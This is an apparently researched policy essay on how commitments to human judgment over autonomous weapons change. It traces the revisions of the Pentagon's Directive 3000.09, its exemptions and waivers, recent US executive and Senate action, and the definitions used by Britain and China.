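# How Institutional Commitments to Human Judgment over Autonomous Systems Change over Time

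## What these commitments say and how they can change

The United States Department of Defense has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The current version of the policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. In its best-known sentence, the department promises that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will leave the people who command and operate them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such a promise is a commitment, a written statement by an institution that it will keep people in charge of some decision or refrain from some use of an autonomous system. Commitments rarely stay the same. Drift is any change over time in what a commitment effectively requires,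 whether or not its text changes.

The Pentagon's sentence is less firm than it sounds. The directive's glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "specific target group", but not "appropriate". The sentence also concerns design. It requires that the weapon allow judgment, which is different from requiring someone to exercise it each time the weapon is used. And "over the use of force" could mean judgment about each target, each attack, or only the decision to switch the weapon on.

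The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) over a city. No fixed number of approvals would suit both. Human Rights Watch (2023) still called the 2023 text a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity of the first one. These positions are compatible, because a standard can be loose for good reasons and also give outsiders little basis for holding the department to account.

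### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of the human role refers to a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. Take an air-defence battery such as the US Army's Patriot, which Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, lists among systems with several modes of autonomy. Its radar picks up an object heading for an airbase. With a human in the loop, the battery works out an intercept but cannot fire until an operator approves that particular shot. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while the operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it fires and nobody can intervene, whether because nobody is watching or because the engagement is over before a person could react.

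The radar and the missiles are the same in each case, so "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Anduril, an American arms company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". According to Just Security, however, the company's chief executive told an interviewer in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop.

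Directive 3000.09 defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only targets or target groups an operator has selected, which is roughly "in the loop". Its operator-supervised autonomous weapons are roughly "on the loop". The match is loose, since "semi-autonomous" also covers a missile that an operator fires at a particular tank formation and that then homes in by itself. The directive does not forbid weapons with the human out of the loop, but a lethal one needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is therefore compatible with all three arrangements.

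### Who makes these promises

Armed forces make these commitments partly for their own protection, since no commander wants a weapon that uses force against people or things its operators never meant to hit. When the 2012 directive first came out, the Federation of American Scientists noted that its stated aim was to limit failures that could lead to such "unintended engagements". The commitments also have diplomatic uses. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, calls the human-judgment phrase a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks.

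Groups of states negotiate such promises in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to the Lieber Institute, more than 70 states there supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control", or something close to it, in March 2026. They want a minimum that applies to everyone. The United States replies that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed threshold would hamper its forces against enemies who face no such limit.

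AI companies are the newest group to make these commitments. They write limits into contracts and usage rules. Early in 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for "any lawful use". AI labs also publish frontier safety policies, which specify the safeguards that certain model capabilities require before the lab continues training or releases the model. These policies restrict the lab itself and involve no customer.

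### The parts of a commitment

A commitment has seven parts: whom it binds, what it covers, the verb, the qualifier, the exceptions, who may change it, and who can enforce it. Someone who wants to weaken a commitment can change any of these, but starting with its best-known phrase is often the worst choice because people watch that wording most closely.

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that this leaves out law enforcement, border control and the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes abroad. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion could be the largest. Software that proposes targets to officers but fires nothing is arguably not a weapon, and Just Security finds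 it unclear whether the directive would cover AI agents that plan operations.

The verb in a commitment determines how strong the duty is ("must" is binding, "should" is a recommendation) and what it requires. A promise to "ensure" a result is harder to keep than a promise to "allow" one. A qualifier such as "appropriate" determines how much discretion is left to the people who apply the rule. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* gives an example from unemployment benefits. If workers receive benefits only until they can find "appropriate alternative employment", whoever decides which jobs they can reasonably turn down has considerable power over what the rule means.

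Most of the directive's exceptions concern the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attack are exempt from it, provided they target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The requirement for human judgment still applies in all these cases, but without the review, three senior officials no longer check whether a weapon complies, which may have much the same effect as suspending the requirement.

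The executive branch can change the promise on its own. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Enforcement is also internal, since the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators, as Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

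A statute would change both of those parts. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on June 10, 2026 that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The department could then no longer drop the phrase on its own. The draft would also require the department to ensure that personnel exercise that judgment, whereas the directive requires only that weapons allow it. Each system would need supervision by operators, a way to intervene or stop it, a fail-safe that permits manual control, monitoring data, and records of how it selected targets. Enforcement is the weak spot, because the draft gives the job of checking performance to the Pentagon's operational testing office, and the Pentagon's own budget request for the year would cut that office's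 funding by two-thirds.

### Five kinds of change

Suppose a navy has this rule for the guns that guard its harbours: "An officer must approve every shot." The rule can change in five ways.

| Kind of change | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening | The issuer weakens the text. | The next edition reads "should approve". A crew with a reason to hurry can now skip the officer. |
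| Reinterpretation | The text stays and its official reading changes. | The navy's lawyers decide that an officer who switches the gun on at dusk has approved every shot until dawn. |
| Outpacing | Text and reading stay, but technology or practice leaves them with little effect. | Attackers begin to send drones by the hundred. The officer still approves every shot, one a second, without looking. |
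| Removal | The issuer deletes the commitment or a whole clause. | The next edition has no sentence about approval. Nothing replaces it. |
| Tightening | The issuer makes the commitment more demanding, more precise or easier to enforce. | The next edition adds that the officer must see a live picture of the target first. The officer must also log the reason for firing. |

Reinterpretation can strengthen a rule as well as weaken it. Mahoney and Thelen cite the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 and more or less deliberately gave weak powers. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts interpreted the law broadly, and the weak rule became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

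Political scientists worked out much of this by studying pensions and parliaments. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) asked how Americans had lost so much protection against economic risk when most social programs had survived attempts to cut them. This happened largely because the programs didn't change as the risks did. Hacker called this drift, meaning a change in a policy's effects without a significant change in its structure. Drift can be deliberate, because opponents of a program can get what they want by blocking every update.

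Mahoney and Thelen sort gradual change into four types. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, new rules go on top of old ones or beside them, as when a government adds vouchers to an existing school system. Drift is close to Hacker's concept of the same name. For example, Japan's Liberal Democratic Party kept its dominance partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities. In conversion, people put an unchanged rule or organisation to a new use. The standard example is the YMCA's turn from religious mission to community centre.

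"Drift" therefore has a narrower meaning in political science than it does for commitments in general, and corresponds only to outpacing. Conversion corresponds to reinterpretation. Displacement includes removal when something new replaces what was removed. Layering has no single counterpart, because an added clause can be a new test or a new loophole. The Senate draft would be layering that tightens the commitment, since it keeps the Pentagon's phrase and adds requirements to it.

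Both works also predict the type of change from how hard a rule is to amend and how much discretion it leaves, but they disagree about vague rules. When many players can block an amendment to such a rule, Hacker expects conversion. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift, because they think those players can veto changes in how people apply the rule as well as in its wording. Hacker's prediction seems to fit weapons treaties better, since any state in a consensus forum can block new words but cannot veto how another state's lawyers read the old ones. The Pentagon's directive is also vague, but its issuer can amend it at will. In that case, Hacker predicts open revision, and Mahoney and Thelen predict conversion.

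### How to tell whether a commitment has drifted

The evidence comes from successive texts, from official readings and from practice, and it gets scarcer in that order.

Comparing versions of a commitment requires judging which wording changes matter. The sentence on human judgment in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* changed from "shall be designed" in 2012 to "will be designed" in 2023. Scharre, who annotated the new text clause by clause, marks that sentence as unchanged, and the swap appears to be stylistic, since the 2023 directive uses "will" almost throughout. A few lines later, the wording changes in substance. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, but now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The next requirement became stricter, because weapons must now complete their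 engagements within a set geographic area as well as a set time. Since the revision loosened one requirement and tightened another, counting the edits can't show whether the directive became stricter overall.

Official readings appear in speeches, legal manuals, press briefings and statements at negotiations. The Lieber Institute reports that in the March 2026 talks the American delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Such remarks are good evidence of how an issuer understands its own words, but weaker evidence of the size of a change, because issuers like their changes to look small. DoD ManTech quotes a Pentagon official calling the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change". The official may well have been right, but would probably have said the same even if the change had been major.

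Practice matters most but is the hardest part for outsiders to see. Hacker criticised earlier scholars for reading the statutes and missing what happened in practice. With weapons, practice is often secret. According to Just Security, the directive is most naturally read to mean that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. Just Security knows of no report to the contrary, but adds that the department has never directly stated that it is not deploying them. It is also hard to show that the reading of a vague promise has shifted, because this requires a definite earlier reading for comparison, and "appropriate" hardly supplies one.

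An institution breaks a promise when it acts against the text in force. If it amends the text first, it may have weakened the promise or corrected a mistake. The 2012 directive, for example, did not make clear to the armed services which office should receive a weapon for review, and the 2023 version corrected this.

Other edits are harder to judge. The old directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only where people were present, which Scharre took to mean that someone could physically shut down a malfunctioning weapon. The new directive drops that condition. An operator must still be able to stop the weapon, but can now do so over a network, so whether the change is a correction or a loosening depends on how much one trusts the network.

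## How the Pentagon's directive kept its main phrase through each revision

The Pentagon made many edits to Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 besides dropping the condition about people on site. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" remained. It occurs four times in the 2012 text and five times in the 2023 text, because the armed services now have an explicit duty to design weapons that allow such judgment. Before, they only had to certify that operators were trained to exercise it.

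The Department of Defense has revised the directive twice. The May 2017 revision made minor administrative changes, updating office titles and references. For example, the original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) cited a 2002 directive on information assurance, and the 2017 version cites a 2014 instruction on cybersecurity instead.

The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 partly because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the rewrite, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release. The timing is therefore not evidence that anyone wanted a different policy, and finding out whether the policy changed requires comparing the clauses.

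### What changed around the phrase

| Part of the directive | November 2012 | January 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Design "shall" allow it | Design "will" allow it | None |
| Person in charge | "Human operator" | "Operator", meaning a person | Almost none |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No such rule | Looser |
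| Weapons exempt from senior review | Three groups | Four groups, with wider limits | Looser |
| Checks before development | Five | Seven | Tighter |
| Checks before fielding | Six | Seven | Tighter |
| Modified weapons | No rule on when an approval lapses | Substantial changes require a new review | Tighter |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No exception for the legal review | Looser |
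| Artificial intelligence | No mention | Five ethical principles apply | Tighter |

The change from "shall" to "will" worried Human Rights Watch, because "shall" indicates a legal obligation. At a briefing for campaign groups on January 30, 2023, a Pentagon official said the revision merely followed the department's style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

Removing the word "human" before "operator" did not change the directive's meaning, because both versions define an operator as a person, which excludes software. A less conspicuous edit in the glossary may matter more. The 2012 version defined "target selection" as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, while the 2023 version defined it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination sounds like a decision, whereas an image classifier can identify things.

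The rule about lost radio links deserves more attention than it has received. The 2012 text required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on drones so that, if the link failed, the weapons would attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A design that broke this rule needed senior approval. The 2023 text drops the rule but still requires senior review for weapons with an autonomous mode, including drones meant to choose their own targets after losing contact. The requirement now depends on what a weapon's makers intend rather than what the weapon would do. Lost links are also when armed forces most want autonomy. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists operations with poor or no communications as the main expected use for such weapons.

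The ethical principles, which date from February 2020, require the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to Horowitz, quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), they already applied to every AI system in the department, weapon or not. Copying them into the directive therefore created few new duties, but it did require reviewers to check for compliance. "Governable" is the most concrete of the five, since it requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. This requirement comes closer to setting a minimum of human control than anything in the sentence about human judgment.

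The three reviewers have changed slightly since 2012, when they were the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The acquisition post split in two in 2018, so the research chief now joins the review before development and the acquisition chief joins the review before fielding. The vice chairman has replaced the chairman.

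### One weapon's way through the review

Suppose the Navy wants an uncrewed patrol boat, armed with small missiles, to guard a strait against fast attack craft. In its ordinary mode, an operator on shore picks each target from the boat's video. In its area mode, the operator marks out a stretch of water, sets a six-hour limit, and lets the software fire at anything it classifies as a hostile attack craft. The area mode makes the boat an autonomous weapon system.

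The directive's review does not apply in the early years of development. Horowitz told reporters that it does not cover science and technology work, so the Navy can build experimental boats and fire their missiles on test ranges without it. Sending a prototype on a real patrol would count as fielding, however, because the 2023 glossary defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use by any route, including prototyping.

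The review comes due before formal development, which for most programmes begins once there is a reviewed preliminary design. The Navy's programme office then turns to the flowchart, a full page that the Pentagon added in 2023. It comes down to four questions, and a yes to any of them means that the boat needs no senior review:

1. Does an earlier approval cover the boat, or will the Navy use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
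2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that fires only at equipment, to defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that fires only at equipment, to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

The answer is no each time, because the Navy wants the area mode for hunting and does not plan to have anyone watching. If the answer had been yes, the Navy would have had to document it. Scharre explains that under the old directive, the acquisition process did not require anyone to check whether a weapon needed a review, so one could pass through without the question being raised. If the Navy is unsure, it can ask the new working group, whose members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff.

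The Navy sends its request to the under secretary for policy, and the working group assembles the paperwork. The three officials then verify seven things:

- The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment in the way planners expect to use the boat.
- The boat finishes its engagements within the intended time and area, and otherwise stops or gets new input from an operator.
- The design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets, such as fishing boats.
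- The design minimises failures and their consequences.
- The Navy has plans for realistic tests.
- The Navy has plans to follow the AI principles.
- Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

In area mode, a person exercises judgment by choosing the area of water and setting the time limit. The directive does not specify whether six hours is too long or how large the area may be. The three officials decide this for each weapon, so their decisions, which the Pentagon does not publish, determine what "appropriate" means in practice.

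After development, officials review the boat a second time, looking more at results than plans. Tests must have shown that the crew's training and the controls allow human judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the software quickly if it goes wrong. The Navy also needs a monitoring regime and a completed legal review. Once the boat is in service, commanders must use it as the officials approved. If the Navy later changes the algorithms, targets or waters so much that they "substantially differ" from what the officials saw, the boat must go through both reviews again.

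The Navy could take the boat out of this process in several ways, most easily by describing its job differently. If the Navy gave the operator on shore a stop button and said that the area mode was there to protect the boat, the answer to the third question would become yes, exempting the boat from the process. According to Scharre, the 2012 text required senior approval for putting a supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vessel. He also notes that the exemption, unlike the one for bases and crewed ships, does not require the attack to be sudden or massed.

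Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". A robot dog that carries supplies could have an autonomous cannon for self-defence without senior approval. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them provided that it did not target people, although tanks and attack craft usually have people inside. In a strait full of hostile boats, almost any shot could count as defence. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, but that safeguard depends on how they understand "defending".

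The Navy could also keep the area mode in the software and instruct crews not to use it. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them. The directive requires review if a weapon is "intended" to work autonomously in any mode, so whether the weapon needs review depends on what the Navy says it intends.

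The remaining way to avoid the review is a waiver for urgent military need, which the deputy secretary of defense grants. The 2012 text listed the three reviewers who could request one, joined by "and", which suggests that they had to ask together. Since 2023 any one of four officials can ask. The new clause also drops the old rule that a waiver could not cover the legal review. The armed services must still separately review the legality of weapons they buy or modify, so the boat would need a legal review anyway, but with a waiver senior officials would not have to confirm it.

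According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. The exemptions carry no such requirement. A service that wanted to avoid scrutiny would therefore have reason to claim an exemption by describing its boat as defensive, rather than request a waiver on grounds of urgency.

It is unclear whether any real weapon has gone through the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that none had yet been required to. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for those that did. But when campaigners asked in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons, and a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop (2023) much the same answer that September.

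### What Human Rights Watch objected to, and the reply

One of the main objections that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made to the 2023 text concerned the removal of the word "control". The old directive aimed to prevent failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The new one refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system", and in places drops the idea altogether. The Pentagon official at the January briefing said the department had removed the word for "technical accuracy" and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

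This edit made the directive consistent with American diplomacy, since the United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in UN talks. The edit probably has little effect on weapons. The word even remains in the glossary entry on semi-autonomous weapons, where "human control" over the choice of targets became "operator control".

Another objection concerned "unintended engagements", which the directive exists to prevent. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worried that a weapon could now hit the right target but harm civilians by wrecking civilian infrastructure, without this counting as a failure. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition to cover anything a weapon targeted without being designed to. Both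 versions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, which would cover the worst of the cases that worried Human Rights Watch. The new wording is still narrower, and it is hard to see how replacing "resulting in damage to" with "against" broadens the definition.

The Pentagon generally defended its revisions by saying that it had clarified the policy without changing it. An official article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), stated that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". Some outside analysts agreed, including Kahn (2023) in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*.

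That description is accurate for the sentence on human judgment and the basic structure of the review, but not for the exemptions. A supervised autonomous weapon on an uncrewed boat needed three senior approvals before January 2023 and none afterwards, which is a change of policy, though perhaps a small one.

Horowitz said the department wanted people inside and outside the Pentagon to have a common understanding of the directive. Yet the revised text still did not explain "appropriate", the term that most needed clarifying, or, as Human Rights Watch added, say who decides what it means. An American white paper of August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, had already called the word a flexible term. The drafters could have said so in the glossary. That would not have satisfied Human Rights Watch, but readers would at least have known that the word set no minimum.

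The revision did clarify how to get a weapon approved. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the new procedures were probably meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", since they now knew which criteria they had to meet. Mary Wareham, who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

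### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026, so the 90-day period for updating the directive ended on September 3. The memorandum gives little detail about what the update should contain. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could easily be read to include a three-signature review.

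The White House memorandum does not use the words "human judgment." Its closest equivalent is controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This describes a human on the loop. A directive that required only supervision would satisfy the definition, although the memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to adopt such a standard or to drop the old one.

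A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by June 26. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also raised the possibility that an adversary could trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to get an ally to close its bases or airspace to the United States. He mentioned human judgment once, as something an update might curtail, but none of his six questions is about the phrase. He was mainly worried about rushed testing and weaker reviews, and a revision could bring both without changing the often-quoted sentence on human judgment.

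Horowitz, by then out of government, was calmer in NOTUS's June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He expected the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields, and saw a chance for Congress to write the human role into law.

### "Always in the loop"

A Defense Department official went further, telling NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions.

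The directive does not support this. The word "loop" appears in neither version. Both versions allow weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator, and the senior review is a procedure for approving them. Two months earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) had warned against this misreading. According to the paper, a person can exercise the required judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon, which then operates on its own.

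The official was right on a generous interpretation, because the same statement promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and someone always decides to switch a weapon on. But by that interpretation, the imagined patrol boat also has a human in the loop during its six hours of unsupervised fire, which most people think the phrase rules out.

The official may instead have been describing practice, but "always" is still an overstatement. When air-defence systems such as the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis run in their fully automated modes, an operator is at most on the loop.

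If the department meant the statement as policy, it would be reading the directive much more strictly than before, and those automated modes would no longer comply. Nothing suggests that the department meant it that way. An unnamed official's remark to a reporter is not binding, and this one contradicts the flexible reading that the United States set out in 2018. The remark can still do harm, because lawmakers who believe the directive already guarantees human approval of every attack have less reason to write that guarantee into law.

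At about the same time, another Pentagon document became public, a revised doctrine on targeting that Bloomberg had seen, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). Humans initiate actions under current rules, but the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, according to Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said that the revision came out of years of study and drew on lessons from many situations. Both outlets are Russian and report the doctrine second-hand, Sputnik in Chinese, so the exact wording is uncertain.

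If the account is accurate, under the doctrine humans may move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Directive 3000.09 would not prevent this, because "appropriate levels of human judgment" permits both arrangements. Much of the change could also happen in software that finds and proposes targets, which the directive arguably does not cover.

### After the deadline

The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. The update may be late, or the department may have issued it without releasing it, although it cleared both earlier versions for public release. If the department has issued an update, the defence committees in Congress should know, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell them about any change to the directive within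 30 days and explain the reasons.

The Senate began trying to write the standard into law in the same week as the president's order. The committee draft of June 10 largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier and that the Republican majority accepted into the base text. Besides the requirements for supervision and record-keeping, the draft would make the directive's review process law, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also set up a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks unless the planning incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the phrase from weapons to planning software, which the directive leaves out.

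The draft would not limit autonomous weapons as such. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and, like the directive, does not specify how much human judgment is appropriate. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. To become law, it would have to pass both chambers, and its provisions on human judgment would have to survive negotiations with the House.

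The same draft would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon has gone ahead with one on its own. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that targets talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and initial operations by October 1, 2027. If Congress passes no legislation, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo. The Pentagon was evidently still waiting for a law on the command at the end of November, which suggests that the defence bill was unfinished or did not contain what the Pentagon needed.

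Under the 2023 text, the military departments, the Special Operations Command and the defence agencies have the duty to submit weapons for senior review, because they develop and buy them. Other combatant commands have duties only as users. Hegseth wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", and Vincent reports that the Pentagon will discuss acquisition powers with Congress. If the command gets to buy its own drones, the Pentagon will have to add it to the list of bodies that must submit weapons for review. Otherwise the organisation with the most autonomous weapons would have no explicit duty to do so.

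### Why the phrase lasted

The phrase may have lasted because it works. Horowitz told NOTUS that the current directive was drafted to adapt to new technologies, and a standard without numbers goes out of date slowly. The phrase also affects practice, since it comes first in the list of checks at both stages of the review and operators have to train to meet it.

The absence of reviews up to 2019 could be a sign that the directive shaped American weapons, because engineers who want to avoid needing three senior signatures have a good reason to keep a person choosing the targets. Some weapons involve people more than the technology requires, as Anduril's Altius drone reportedly does. But Just Security attributes such restraint partly to the remaining weaknesses of autonomous systems, and commanders who distrusted the technology would show the same restraint without a directive.

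The other explanation is that the phrase forbids so little that nobody has needed to remove it. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Several of the clauses that were loosened or removed that year were more specific: the lost-link rule, the condition that people be on site, and the protection of the legal review from waivers. Rules like these are much more likely to constrain a programme manager than the word "appropriate" is. This argument has limits, because the 2023 revision also added specific rules, such as the limit on geographic area and the new review for modified weapons.

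The Pentagon also had a diplomatic reason to keep the wording. American delegates had defended the phrase at the UN for years, and Scharre thought changing it would have been "very significant". Dropping it would have done the United States some diplomatic harm in Geneva and gained the Pentagon almost nothing, since the phrase already allowed the department to build what it wanted.

The directive's history also bears on Hacker's disagreement with Mahoney and Thelen about vague rules that their issuer can easily amend. Hacker expected the issuer to revise such rules openly, as the Pentagon did in 2023 with the clauses around the phrase. Mahoney and Thelen expected people to put the old words to new uses. The "always in the loop" statement is a new reading of the old words, but it is a single official's remark, and it made the promise sound stricter.

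On balance, the phrase survived more because it is permissive than because it is useful. That judgment concerns the wording, and the phrase may still have influenced how engineers design weapons. The best evidence of such influence would be a case in which reviewers rejected a weapon, or made a service change it, because it left too little room for human judgment. No such case is public, but if one exists, it may appear in the reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon must send Congress each year through 2029.

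## How definitions decide which weapons a promise covers

A promise about autonomous weapons covers only the weapons that its issuer calls autonomous. The definition is often in a glossary that few people read. By changing or reinterpreting it, an institution can make the promise cover more weapons, or none, without rewording the promise itself.

The operator of a loitering munition might mark out a box 20 kilometres square on a map, set the target type to "mobile rocket launcher" and launch. The munition circles over the box for up to two hours, compares its camera images with a stored profile, and dives at the first launcher it finds, probably killing the crew. Nobody approves the strike, although the operator can call it off by radio. A similar weapon, Israel's Harpy drone, has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as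 arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

### The American line between autonomous and semi-autonomous

According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most common definition of autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which defines them as weapons that select their own targets. The loitering munition fits this definition because the operator chose only a type of vehicle, and the munition chose which vehicle to attack. It therefore needs the three senior approvals. The radio link does not exempt it, because it is searching for targets to attack rather than defending something.

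Now suppose a reconnaissance drone has spotted six launchers on a road, and the army buys a version of the munition meant only for attacking groups like that one. This version is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The two versions could be identical inside, because the category depends on what a weapon is "intended to only engage" (quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

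A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", but how specific the group must be is unclear. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels, which suggests that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad. But Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The question is whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. If Pentagon lawyers decided that they may, "specific target group" would come close to meaning any tank in the area, and many hunting weapons would avoid senior review without any change to the directive's text.

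### Britain's very demanding definition

The British Ministry of Defence defined "autonomous" narrowly. Under its 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, and again under the 2017 publication that replaced it, a system was autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. A machine that followed preset rules in response to its sensors was only "automated".

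By this test the loitering munition is automated, because it cannot understand the purpose of destroying the launchers or decide that destroying a bridge would serve that purpose better.

The 2017 publication also promised that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, and added that such systems did not yet exist and might never. Britain could have bought thousands of these loitering munitions without breaking that promise. A separate assurance that British weapons would always be under human control did cover them, but officials counted setting an automatic weapon's parameters as human control. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the ministry's definition of autonomy differed from those of most other governments and asked for it to be changed, but the ministry declined.

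The ministry's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which clearly includes the loitering munition. But this requirement is much weaker than a promise not to develop such weapons. Real-time supervision can satisfy it, and so can setting the weapon's operating parameters, which the operator did by drawing the box and choosing the target type. Britain had replaced a strict promise that covered almost no weapons with a looser one that covered a great many. When another Lords committee asked for an operational definition of autonomous weapons in 2023, the government refused, arguing in part that a narrow one could soon be out of date.

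### China's five traits

In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper that year listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- The weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
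- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

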